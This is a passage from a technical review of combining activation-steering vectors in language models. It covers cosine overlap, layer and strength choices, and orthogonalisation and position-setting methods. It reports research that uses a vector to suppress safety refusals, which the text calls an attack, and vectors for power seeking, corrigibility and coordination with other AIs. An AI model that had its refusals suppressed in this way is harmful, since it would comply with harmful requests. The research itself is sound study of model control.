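The cosine between two steering vectors can also reflect incidental features of the examples used to build them. For the collapse and mathematics tests, Deng subtracted the same baseline prompt's activations from those of all three expert prompts, which could create overlap. Suppose the activations e₁, e₂ and b each have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The differences e₁ − b and e₂ − b have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the cosine between e₁ and e₂ is 0. Real activations won't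 fit this example exactly, but some of the similarity between Deng's vectors may come from the shared baseline.

Examples can also mix the traits themselves. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute part of the overlap between their warmth and sycophancy vectors to training items that showed both traits when they were meant to show only one. Hardly any items were warm without being sycophantic. Kang and colleagues found a slight overlap between language and conciseness in late layers. It was larger for languages that take more tokens to write, so it may reflect text length more than shared behaviour.

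*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) offers a way to judge whether the cosine between two steering vectors is high. The study built emotion vectors for a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, then rebuilt each vector from two separate groups of speakers and compared the two versions. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared voices. The two versions of anger had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise, so anger and surprise were almost as alike as two versions of anger. Sadness was closer to itself than to any other emotion by a margin of 0.58, and steering could reliably produce only the emotions with wide margins. A deployer can run the same test by splitting the example pairs for each behaviour in half and building a vector from each half.

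Vectors also need to be built from enough examples. For most of the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement somewhat.

Accidental components of steering vectors can hide a conflict as well as make one appear where there is none. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random orthogonal direction to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effects, so a vector can carry a large component that has no visible effect. If two unit vectors with a cosine of −0.45 each gain a different inert component of length 1, their measured cosine moves to about −0.23, but the parts that affect behaviour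 conflict as much as before.

### How well cosine predicts side effects

The clearest support for using cosine to check for conflict comes from changes to the meaning of single words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took 301 words and 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They shifted a word's input vector along one scale, then asked the model to place the word on the others. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call it kind. In Gemma 3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these off-target effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. The most closely aligned pairs produced shifts of about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern more weakly. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also found that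 similarity between concept directions predicted errors on combined concepts in most of its tests.

Cosine similarity does much worse on behaviours. In Ong and colleagues' tests of 67 behaviours, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit. The best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%, and the best measure differed between models.

One reason is that a pair of vectors has only one cosine, while the side effects can differ depending on which behaviour is steered. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, so no measure of similarity can predict both signs correctly for those pairs.

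Another reason is that the layers after the injection are nonlinear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear readout of one feature also picks up any active feature whose direction overlaps with it, whereas a nonlinear readout can suppress small interference. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, x − 0.3), where x is its input. An overlap of 0.2 then produces no output, while an overlap of 0.46 produces 0.16. Nonlinearity can also make orthogonal vectors interact. If x and y are the inputs from two such vectors, a unit that outputs max(0, x + y − 1.5) gives 0 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1, so testing the vectors separately would miss the interaction.

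Ong and colleagues built a better predictor than cosine similarity by modelling part of how a change passes through the layers. Using ordinary, unsteered replies, they fitted a linear map W that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. They also fitted a probe rⱼ that scores behaviour j from the activations at that later layer. The predicted effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ, which can differ from the predicted effect of vⱼ on behaviour i. For new vectors, the rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the largest predicted effects, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. It takes far more work than computing a cosine, because each model needs one to two thousand ordinary replies, with a judge's score for every behaviour. It also leaves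 much of the variation in side effects unexplained.

Another of their results may be more useful to a company that wants shorter replies. A single pattern, running from elaborate to terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. A conciseness vector acts directly on that pattern, so it is likely to affect behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation even if its cosine similarity to the company's other vectors is low.

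The behavioural evidence so far covers the side effects of one vector at a time. Results for pairs are scarcer and don't follow the angles closely. Ghasemi and colleagues tried simple combinations of the concise and expert directions, rotating activations towards them instead of adding vectors. When they summed the changes from the two rotations, conciseness rose from 5.75 to 6.06 out of 10 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.63. Empathy and sycophancy, whose directions are less opposed, did no better under the same treatment. Empathy rose from 6.75 to 6.88, while sycophancy fell from 1.94 to 1.88. All these differences are small.

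A low average cosine between vectors also doesn't show that they can be combined without interference. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.09 between personality vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, and cautions that combinations of traits on Qwen3.5 9B behaved in ways its linear account did not capture. An average can also hide a strong conflict between two vectors. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the agreeableness vector had a cosine of −0.55 with neuroticism, but its mean cosine with all four other traits was only 0.10 because the remaining three were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.37.

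### A rule for screening vectors

The checks are still worth running, since they can expose a bad combination before the deployer pays for any generated text.

1. At each candidate layer, multiply every vector by its tuned strength, sign included, and calculate the share of its push that it keeps in the sum.
2. If every share lies between 0.7 and 1.3, add the vectors and test the result. Otherwise, first change the strengths, try another layer or separate the vectors geometrically. A negative share rules out plain addition at those settings.
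3. Run the model over some ordinary text with all the vectors on, and compare the norm of its activations with the unsteered norm at every layer. If the gap keeps widening, lower the strengths or steer fewer layers.

The limits of 0.7 and 1.3 are a judgement rather than a tested standard. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* used a looser rule, separating only pairs of vectors with a cosine above 0.5, because separating every pair made steering much less effective.

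The rule will raise some false alarms. A shared baseline or mixed examples can produce a high cosine between behaviours that combine well, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes vectors for reasoning habits that overlapped but controlled distinct mechanisms. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary adjustment, but a missed conflict is more serious because the deployer then combines vectors that interfere. Vectors that pass therefore still need a behavioural test. Refusal is the clearest example. Li and colleagues traced changes in refusal to overlap with the refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with that direction and its measured effect on refusal, so even vectors with a small cosine need a refusal test.

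## Adding several steering vectors at chosen layers and strengths

The simplest way to combine steering vectors is to multiply each by its strength and add them all to the model's activations as it generates. This method needs no training beyond building the vectors, and the operator can change or remove any of them later. But the operator must still decide whether to use one layer or several, raw vectors or vectors rescaled to length 1, a sum or a mean, and one strength for all the vectors or a separate strength for each. Researchers have chosen differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement about whether addition works.

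### Sums, means and shared strengths

The sum and the mean of several steering vectors point the same way and differ only in length. If four vectors are orthogonal and each has length 1, their sum has length 2. Adding it pushes the activation by 1 along each vector and moves it twice as far overall as one vector would. The mean has length 0.5 and pushes by 0.25 along each vector, a quarter of the push that worked when each was used alone. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang et al., 2026) merges persona vectors by averaging them, which avoids a large displacement but weakens every persona unless the operator raises the strength.

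Rescaling steering vectors to unit length matters only if they share a strength. When each strength is tuned separately, raw and unit vectors give the same result, because a vector of length 5 at strength 2 is the same as a unit vector at strength 10. With a shared strength, the longest raw vector can dominate the sum, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out. Unit vectors prevent that, but they push every behaviour equally, regardless of how much steering each one requires.

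Adding two steering vectors at equal strength may not be the best way to combine them. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight personality dimensions by comparing the ten fictional characters who scored highest on each dimension with the ten who scored lowest. For twelve pairs of dimensions, they also built a joint vector from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores. The weighted sum of the two single vectors that came closest to the joint vector often had unequal weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the best weights for logical consistency and exploring possibilities were 0.93 and 0.25.

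Even the best weighted sum missed part of the joint vector. On average, the missing part was 0.38 times the joint vector's length on Llama, 0.35 on Qwen3 8B and 0.19 on Gemma 3 4B. A missing part of 0.38 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.92 between the sum and the joint vector, so the two still point in similar directions. Some of the missing part may be noise from using only 20 characters per vector. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the weighted sum steers the model as well as the joint vector does.

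Vectors added at different layers can still interfere, because a vector added at layer 6 is still present in some form when a second is added at layer 14. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes interference partly to the first vector distorting the activations to which the second is added. The argument for using separate layers is that behaviours respond to steering at different depths, so a layer that suits one vector may not suit another.

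### One merged vector or several layers

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made an early comparison of these options in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They tried to control five behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat at once: opposition to immigration, agreeableness, myopia (preferring small rewards now to larger ones later), political sycophancy and wealth seeking. They asked the model questions with two possible answers and measured the share of answers that matched each behaviour. They first tuned each vector alone, rejecting any setting that produced more than 5% invalid answers or made the model choose the same option more than 95% of the time, because if a model always answers "A", its answers no longer depend on the questions.

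They then merged the five vectors into one in eight ways. They weighted each vector by its tuned strength or left it unweighted, took the sum or the mean, and added or subtracted the result. They called the outcome largely unsuccessful. At layer 15, none of the merged vectors had a substantial effect on wealth seeking. Adding a merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration and subtracting it made the model more opposed, the reverse of what they intended. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, but subtracting the weighted sum had the opposite effect, making the model more myopic than it was without steering.

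Injecting each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better than merging them. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they had under their own vectors alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less, and less reliably. Sycophancy barely changed, but its vector had not worked alone either. Accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of −1 and +1. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected vectors at neighbouring layers to disrupt one another, and concluded that this disruption did less harm than merging.

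The comparison gave separate layers an advantage, though, because the researchers tested the separate vectors at 81 shared strengths between −2 and 2 but each merged direction at only two sizes, the sum and the mean. With five vectors, the mean is a fifth as long as the sum, and a size between the two might have worked better. Size is less likely to explain the reversed effects, which suggest that the vectors overlapped.

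More recent results are mixed. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) steered seven unwanted traits, such as power seeking and hallucination, in one group of four and one group of three. They measured how steeply a judge's score for each trait rose with the steering strength. Across the seven traits and two ways of building the vectors, adding the vectors at separate layers produced a steeper slope than adding their average in 11 of 14 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 6 of 14 on Mistral 7B. Averaging four vectors cuts each to a quarter of its strength, so part of the advantage on Llama may again come from this difference in strength.

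### Strengths that change during generation

A constant strength can be too weak for the first word of a reply and too strong for the rest. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) studied this on Mistral 7B in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered the model towards one of four languages, towards safe or unsafe answers, and towards a formal or informal style. They applied vectors to every attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) in every layer, with a separate vector for each position in the reply.

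Steering only the first token usually failed. In one test, the researchers asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian. The reply began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering at a constant strength kept the reply in Italian, but at strength 4 the Italian was nonsense. Reducing the strength steadily to zero did less damage and kept most of the effect.

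Their own method recalculates the strength at every token. It takes the next-token probabilities without steering, p, and the probabilities with strong steering at a strength of 2, q, keeps only the likeliest tokens, and sets

α = min(D(p‖q), 2)

where D is the KL divergence. Suppose that at the start of a reply the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 90% and an Italian word 10%, and strong steering reverses the two. The divergence is 1.76, so the vector runs at nearly full strength. A few Italian words later, the unsteered model might give Italian 90% by itself and the steered model 95%. The strength then drops to 0.02.

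Each property gets its own strength, so a vector that has already had its effect stops adding to the total disturbance. In tests that combined a language with unsafe or informal answers, this method gave the best balance of control and fluency in most cases. The strengths usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Worked examples in the prompt mostly controlled the language and had little effect on the other property.

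The method requires running the model extra times for every token to produce the two sets of probabilities. The divergence measures how much a vector changes the output but not whether the change is the intended one, so a vector that merely disrupts the text would also get a high strength. Every combination in these tests included a language, which may be unusually easy to combine with other behaviours.

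*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strengths before each reply. The model predicts from the conversation how far to shift each of five personality traits, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the software adds the vectors for shifts larger than 0.5 in either direction. SYNC keeps the strength constant and changes the layer. At each token, it adds a trait's vector at layers where the activations have recently moved towards that vector more than towards the others. SYNC had the steepest slope in 21 of the 28 comparisons that Wicaksana and colleagues ran. But it also adds an averaged vector at every layer while the model processes the prompt, so those comparisons alone don't show that the choice of layers caused the steeper slopes.

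### How much expression falls as vectors are added

Subbiah and colleagues ran the broadest test of combinations, drawing on their 36 style traits and two models. For each pair of traits, they started from the layer (16 or 20) and the strength that had worked best for each vector alone. They compared four methods:

- **Orthogonalised sum:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
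- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own best layer and tuned strength. If the two best layers are the same, move the second vector by one layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** rescale each vector to length 1, take the average and multiply it by one shared strength.

The table shows how far the average trait score fell from its level under a single vector, and how coherent the output was. Both use scales from 0 to 100.

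| Method | Qwen: fall in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits, and only unit norm kept coherence above 75, the minimum the researchers had used when tuning single vectors. They suggest that vectors at different layers amplify each other's effects until the text becomes incoherent, whereas vectors at the same layer can balance each other.

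A difference in steering strength is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer. With two traits, averaging halves that strength, so each unit vector gets the same push as a typical raw vector at strength 1. The individually tuned strengths came from a search between roughly 1 and 5. Unit norm therefore probably pushed less than the other methods, and a weaker push would produce both clearer text and weaker traits. This doesn't explain the result on Qwen at layer 20, where unit norm gave stronger traits than any other method as well as clearer text.

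When two vectors have different best layers, the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean both reduce to the different-layers method, so these three methods can differ only on pairs that share a best layer.

Each of these drops is interference, but they don't show that the vectors interact. A vector for bullet points might suppress rhyme whenever it is switched on, even by itself, and the loss of rhyme would then be an ordinary off-target effect.

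The researchers then combined up to four traits on summaries and emails, where a judge scored each trait from −2 to 2. Expression fell with each added trait under every method, and by four traits most methods scored zero or below. The unit-norm outputs became more coherent, while the other methods produced incoherent text. Averaging would predict this, since each of four unit vectors gets only half the push that each of two gets. Subbiah and colleagues similarly conclude that the shared strength probably needs retuning whenever the number of traits changes. No method was best on both models. At layer 20, unit norm gave the best balance for Qwen, and the tuned mean gave the best balance for Llama. Many of these vectors had already lost some of their effect on summaries and emails when used alone, so interference doesn't explain all of the low scores.

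### Comparing with a prompt and with each vector alone

Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined vectors for three aims: replying in a chosen language, being concise, and complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The last is an attack, but it is convenient for research because its effect is large and easy to detect. They tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, with nine target languages.

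Each vector was added at whichever of four candidate layers worked best for it alone. This was the earliest candidate for the language vector and the next one for the conciseness and refusal vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the language vector went into layer 6 at strength 4 and the other two into layer 14 at strength 6. When all three were on, the software summed the conciseness and refusal vectors at their shared layer.

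The score for a combination was the harmonic mean of its success at each aim and the relevance of the replies. A low score on any one component lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary mean. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. For comparison, the researchers prompted the unsteered model with instructions such as "The answer should be brief".

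Combining the language and refusal-suppression vectors beat prompting on all four models when results were averaged across languages, with the largest and most consistent margin on Llama 70B. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally did worse than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Combining all three vectors beat prompting on every model, but the results varied even more.

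This ranking may reflect the prompts as much as the vectors. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when a prompt tells it to answer them, and Kang and colleagues note that their prompted models often refused. Prompting is therefore a weak competitor whenever one aim is to suppress refusals. A model can much more easily follow a request for a short answer in German, so prompting is a strong competitor for that combination, which a deployer is more likely to want.

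Beating a prompt also doesn't show that the effects of two vectors add up. Suppose the customer-service assistant answers 60% of questions accurately with no intervention, 65% with a prompt, 80% with an honesty vector alone, and 70% with both the honesty and conciseness vectors. The combination beats the prompt by five points, but it improves accuracy by only half as much as the honesty vector does alone. Testing whether the effects add up requires scores for each vector alone, on the same prompts and the same scale.

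Kang and colleagues compare single and combined steering for each language, but interference is hard to measure from their scores. The language-only score averages language and relevance on harmless requests. The score for language with refusal suppression adds compliance to the average and uses harmful requests. A difference between the two scores could come from the prompts or the added component as well as from interference.

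Feng and colleagues produced two effects at once by simply adding vectors at a single layer. When they added the vectors for an outgoing and a compassionate personality, the model scored high on both extraversion and agreeableness in a personality questionnaire rewritten as short scenarios. Subtracting the compassion vector instead kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. But they compared these scores with the unsteered model's, so we can't tell whether each vector kept its full effect when combined with the other.

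### Why two studies disagree about separate layers

Subbiah and colleagues got mostly incoherent text when they added vectors at different layers, while Kang and colleagues recommend doing so. These findings conflict partly because the two groups used different baselines. Subbiah and colleagues found that a combination can score 20 points below its single vectors, but such a combination can still outperform a prompt.

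Several other differences may also matter, but neither study isolated them, so what follows is inference. The most plausible is the strength of each vector before the vectors were combined. Subbiah and colleagues chose the settings that produced the strongest trait while still meeting their coherence floor, which often leaves a vector close to the point where the text breaks down. Two such vectors can easily cross that point together. Kang and colleagues chose settings by a score that included relevance and coherence, so they gave up some effect for clearer text.

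The distance between layers also differed. Kang and colleagues put the language vector 8 to 20 layers before the others. Subbiah and colleagues separated each pair of vectors by at most four layers and sometimes by only one, which is close to adding both at the same layer. A longer gap may let the model turn the first vector's effect into an ordinary representation of, say, German text before the second is added. A long gap isn't always necessary, though, because van der Weij and colleagues used five neighbouring layers and still got full effects on two behaviours.

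The kind of trait may also matter. A reply can be in German whether or not it is a refusal, so those two traits rarely conflict. Style traits often affect the same sentences. For example, it is harder to write a summary in screenplay format if it also has to rhyme.

Normalisation is an unlikely cause. Kang and colleagues used unit vectors, and Subbiah and colleagues used raw ones at different layers, but both tuned a separate strength for each vector, which cancels any difference in length.

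Kang and colleagues suggest that their vectors combine well because they are nearly orthogonal. As preliminary support, they cite Qwen 32B, where adding refusal suppression lowered the score only in German and Russian, the languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosine with the refusal vector. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they injected the language vector at layer 12 and the refusal vector at layer 28. Interference depends on the overlap between the refusal vector and whatever remains of the language vector by layer 28, which a cosine between two vectors from the same layer doesn't measure.

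### Vectors with opposed aims

So far the aims have been at least compatible. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, combined two that conflict. They built one vector from 100 passages based on Steven Spielberg's films, which they treat as morally optimistic, and another from 100 passages based on Martin Scorsese's, which they treat as dark. They mixed the two as unit vectors,

v = (1 − m)s + mc

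where s is the Spielberg vector, c is the Scorsese vector and m is Scorsese's share. They added the mixture at layers 20 to 38 of a 14-billion-parameter model and asked for short scenes about a moral choice.

A classifier trained to tell the two styles apart gave the Spielberg style a probability near 100% for an even mixture, and still 97% when Scorsese's share was 75%. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that one direction dominates the other, perhaps because training has already made the model favour optimistic text. A simpler possibility is that the Scorsese vector doesn't reliably produce Scorsese-like text even on its own, since the classifier still gave the Spielberg style 49% when only that vector was applied. Sahoo and Shenk got the same result for the even mixture at several strengths, but so would anyone using a vector that works poorly at every strength.

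Moral tone didn't follow the mixing ratio either. At a strength of 1, the darkest scenes came from a mixture that was 25% Scorsese, while a second classifier rated scenes from the pure Scorsese vector as neutral. When the researchers steered only layer 28, the two vectors moved the tone by similar amounts in opposite directions. This suggests that steering 19 layers at once overwhelmed the model, much as steering 12 did in Deng's experiments.

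Mixing the vectors also appeared to make the text more coherent. At a strength of 2, the pure vectors gave perplexities of about 28 and 20, while mixtures with Scorsese shares of 25% and 50% gave 8 to 9. Sahoo and Shenk explain this by the length of the mixture:

‖v‖² = 1 − 2m(1 − m)(1 − cos(s, c))

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.29, so an even mixture has a length of about 0.80 and pushes the model 20% less than either vector alone. The study proposes mixing opposed vectors to steer strongly without losing coherence, but it did not compare the mixture with a single vector at 80% strength, which would disturb the model just as little. The mixtures also didn't clearly produce better prose. At high strengths, their sentences averaged 280 to 305 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the study's limit of 200 tokens per scene. Perplexity can be low for rambling or repetitive text,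 so a deployer should not judge quality by perplexity alone.

### Tuning a combination

Tuning every strength separately means testing many combinations. Four vectors with five candidate strengths each give 625, before any choice of layer. A faster approach is to start with the strengths that worked for each vector alone and multiply them all by the same factor, trying perhaps 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. This procedure is a judgement based on the results above, and none of the studies tested it in this form.

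The customer-service company could start by adding its honesty and conciseness vectors, each at its own best layer, and testing the four factors on real customer questions. At each factor, it would record accuracy, reply length and coherence, and compare them with the scores for each vector alone. If coherence drops, a lower factor should help. If the replies read well but one behaviour has weakened, the company can raise that vector's strength or try both vectors at one layer. It should test every arrangement over the same range of factors, so that it doesn't mistake weaker steering for a better method.

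Adding a third vector means repeating the sweep, because the best factor for two may be too high for three. Two well-chosen vectors may also be the practical limit. In that case, the company could use the prompt for conciseness and keep the vectors for behaviours that a prompt can't control. When Kang and colleagues combined conciseness with a language, prompting generally did better than steering.

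## Separating overlapping steering vectors by geometry

Tuning the strengths can't always stop two vectors from interfering. Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm but not sycophantic. The vectors for those two traits point in similar directions, so adding the warmth vector and subtracting the sycophancy vector cancels much of both. Multiplying both strengths by the same factor doesn't change the proportion that cancels.

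Three geometric remedies for overlapping steering vectors need no training. An operator can subtract from one vector the part that lies along the other, move each activation to a chosen position instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, or rotate the activation within a low-dimensional subspace that contains all the vectors.

An invented two-dimensional example illustrates all three. Let the sycophancy vector be s = (1, 0) and the warmth vector w = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Plain addition of w and −s gives (−0.2, 0.6). The dot products of this sum with s and w are −0.2 and 0.2, so each trait gets only a fifth of the push it would get alone.

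### Subtracting the overlap

To remove from w its component along s, which has length 1, the operator computes

w′ = w − (w · s)s

In the example, w′ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), which is orthogonal to s. With more vectors, the operator subtracts each vector's components along the vectors already processed. This procedure is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation.

The combination is now w′ − s = (−1, 0.6), which gives sycophancy its full push of −1. But the push along w is −0.44, away from warmth, because s still has a component along w. Removing the overlap from one vector preserves only the other vector's full effect. Removing it from s instead gives warmth its full push of 1 but moves the activation 0.44 towards sycophancy.

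The method works better when a deployer wants more of both traits. In that case, adding s and w directly moves the activation by 1.8 along each vector, which may be too much. Adding s + w′ instead moves it by 1 along s and 1.16 along w.

When the aims are opposed, some displacement always gives both traits their full push. In the example, this displacement is (−1, 3), which has a length of 3.2. If the two vectors were orthogonal, the displacement would have a length of only 1.4.

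Little evidence suggests that subtraction works by itself. Deng calls it necessary, but GEMS solved almost as many mathematics problems without it. When Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised pairs of style vectors, the traits still weakened and the text fell below their coherence threshold.

Ogasawara and colleagues got a better result on warmth and sycophancy. The table shows both traits as percentages, with the sycophancy vector at −1 and the warmth vector at +1.

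| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Addition after subtracting the overlap | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Setting positions in separated coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the overlap recovered 12 of the 31.5 points of warmth that plain addition had lost, and setting positions recovered one more point. The chatbot was still much colder than the unsteered model, partly because the sycophancy vector lowers warmth even when used alone.

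The adjustment improved results on this test, but the dot products don't predict that. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, removing the sycophancy direction from the warmth vector reduces the push along w from 1 − c to 1 − c − c², so warmth should have fallen further. Sycophancy should have returned to 46.0, the score its own vector produces alone, because the adjusted warmth vector no longer moves the activation along s, but it stayed at 51.5. The warmth score may depend mostly on the part of the warmth vector that it doesn't share with sycophancy, or the adjusted vector may have run at a higher effective strength. In either case, a deployer has to measure the benefit directly.

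### Setting a position instead of pushing

Plain addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Ogasawara and colleagues propose parameterised steering, which moves every activation to the same position along the vector. Let a be the average activation on examples with the trait, b the average on examples without it, and u the steering vector rescaled to length 1. For a setting α, the target is

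t(α) = ½(1 + α)a + ½(1 − α)b

so +1 means the average of the examples with the trait, −1 the average of those without it, and 0 the midpoint. In practice, the researchers replace the two averages with the ends of the steerable interval. The new activation is

x′ = x + (u · t(α) − u · x)u

Suppose two tokens have positions of 0.5 and 2 along the sycophancy vector. Adding −1 moves them to −0.5 and 1, so the second token still looks sycophantic. Setting the position to −1 instead moves both tokens there, and repeating this changes nothing. However, it also removes any differences between tokens along that vector, including differences the model might have used for something else.

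When two vectors overlap, the order in which their positions are set changes the result. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0) and the targets are −1 along the sycophancy vector s and +1 along the warmth vector w. Setting sycophancy first moves the activation to (−1, 0). Setting warmth then moves it to (0.44, 1.08), which changes its position along s from −1 to 0.44 and undoes the first setting. In the opposite order, the activation ends at (−1, 0.6), with sycophancy at its target but warmth at −0.44. Subtracting the overlap produced the same two end points. An operator who cares most about one trait should therefore keep its vector whole when subtracting the overlap, or set its position last when setting positions.

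To remove the order effect, Ogasawara and colleagues describe the activation in different coordinates. They write it as

x = z₁s + z₂w + r

where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of the two vectors it contains and r is the part orthogonal to both. They change z₁ and z₂ to their target values and put the pieces back together. The activation (1.8, 0.6), for example, is 1s + 1w. Setting z₁ to −1 gives −s + w = (−0.2, 0.6) and leaves z₂ at 1. Because each setting changes only its own coordinate, the two orders give the same result, which the researchers prove for any number of vectors that aren't combinations of one another. The calculation is cheap, since it only has to solve for as many unknowns as there are traits.

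The word "orthogonal" in the method's name refers to these coordinates, and the vectors still overlap in the original space. When z₁ changes from 1 to −1, the dot product of the activation with w falls from 1.8 to 0.2, even though z₂ stays at 1. If a later layer detects warmth through that dot product, the warmth it detects will still drop sharply.

The new coordinates also make no difference to an additive method, because adding α to z₁ changes the activation by exactly αs, just as plain addition does. The appendix allows an additive update in these coordinates, but that update can't have raised warmth from 30 to 42. The additive method in the warmth test must be the subtraction described above, which is also how the researchers describe it when they discuss that test.

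### How much of the gain comes from setting positions

Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits on Llama 2 7B Chat. Their multiple-choice questions covered power seeking, wealth seeking, myopia, coordination with other AIs, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The score is again the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. They measured two things for each trait while steering the other.

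Sensitivity is how much a trait's score varies when only the other trait's setting changes. It is the standard deviation of the score as the other trait's setting moves from −2 to 2 and the measured trait's setting stays fixed, averaged over the measured trait's settings. Range is the gap between the trait's highest and lowest scores as its own setting moves between −1 and +1 and the other stays fixed. Good control needs low sensitivity and a wide range.

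The averages below cover five pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, measured in both directions.

| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting positions | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting positions in separated coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Setting positions roughly doubled the range even without separating the coordinates. Separation then added nothing to the average when the other trait was at −1 and about 0.5 when it was at +1. It didn't lower the overall sensitivity, which was 0.83 with separation and averaged 0.67 across the two orders without it. It did share the sensitivity equally between the traits, so that neither depends on being set last.

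Pairs with almost no overlap support this reading. Wealth seeking and myopia have a cosine of 0.03, so there is almost nothing to separate. Setting positions still cut the sensitivity of wealth seeking from 0.57 to about 0.22, with or without separation. But it also reduced the range for myopia from 2.0 to 1.3 when wealth seeking was at −1.

In some pairs, separation widened the range of the weaker trait, a benefit the averages hide. With corrigibility at −1, coordination had a range of 0.22 when only positions were set and 1.54 when the coordinates were also separated, while corrigibility's range fell slightly, from 7.32 to 6.64. When power seeking was paired with coordination, separation raised coordination's range from 0.96 to 1.97 and reduced power seeking's from 4.65 to 3.27. A deployer who needs usable control over both traits may prefer the separated version even though its average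 is no better.

In a test that steered three traits of Llama 3.1 8B at once, setting positions without separation did best on all of them.

| Method | Less bias | Less toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition, calibrated | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting positions | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting positions in separated coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

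The same paper also reports less favourable results. When the researchers scored the Llama 2 pairs by the share of answers that matched the trait, setting positions alone no longer beat plain addition with the other trait at −1 (0.23 against 0.24), although separated coordinates still did (0.33). On Qwen3 8B, even the separated method had a smaller average range than plain addition when the other trait was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). In one Qwen3 pair, the coordination trait hardly responded to its own setting.

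The largest discrepancy appeared when Ogasawara and colleagues let the model write full replies and had GPT-5-mini rate each trait from 0 to 10. With the other trait at −1, the average range was 1.95 for plain addition and 2.24 for separated coordinates, but only 0.09 for setting positions without separation. At +1, the figures were 2.79, 3.29 and 0.16. Setting positions without separation therefore had almost no effect on written text, though it supplied most of the gain on multiple-choice questions. Ogasawara and colleagues don't explain why. The replies it produced may have been too broken to show any trait, but they published no test of this.

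The judged results matter more for the customer-service company because it cares about written replies. In those results, separated coordinates scored 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10 higher than plain addition, averaged over three pairs of traits measured in both directions. The gain is modest, so separated coordinates are worth trying only after plain addition has failed.

### Rotating within a joint subspace

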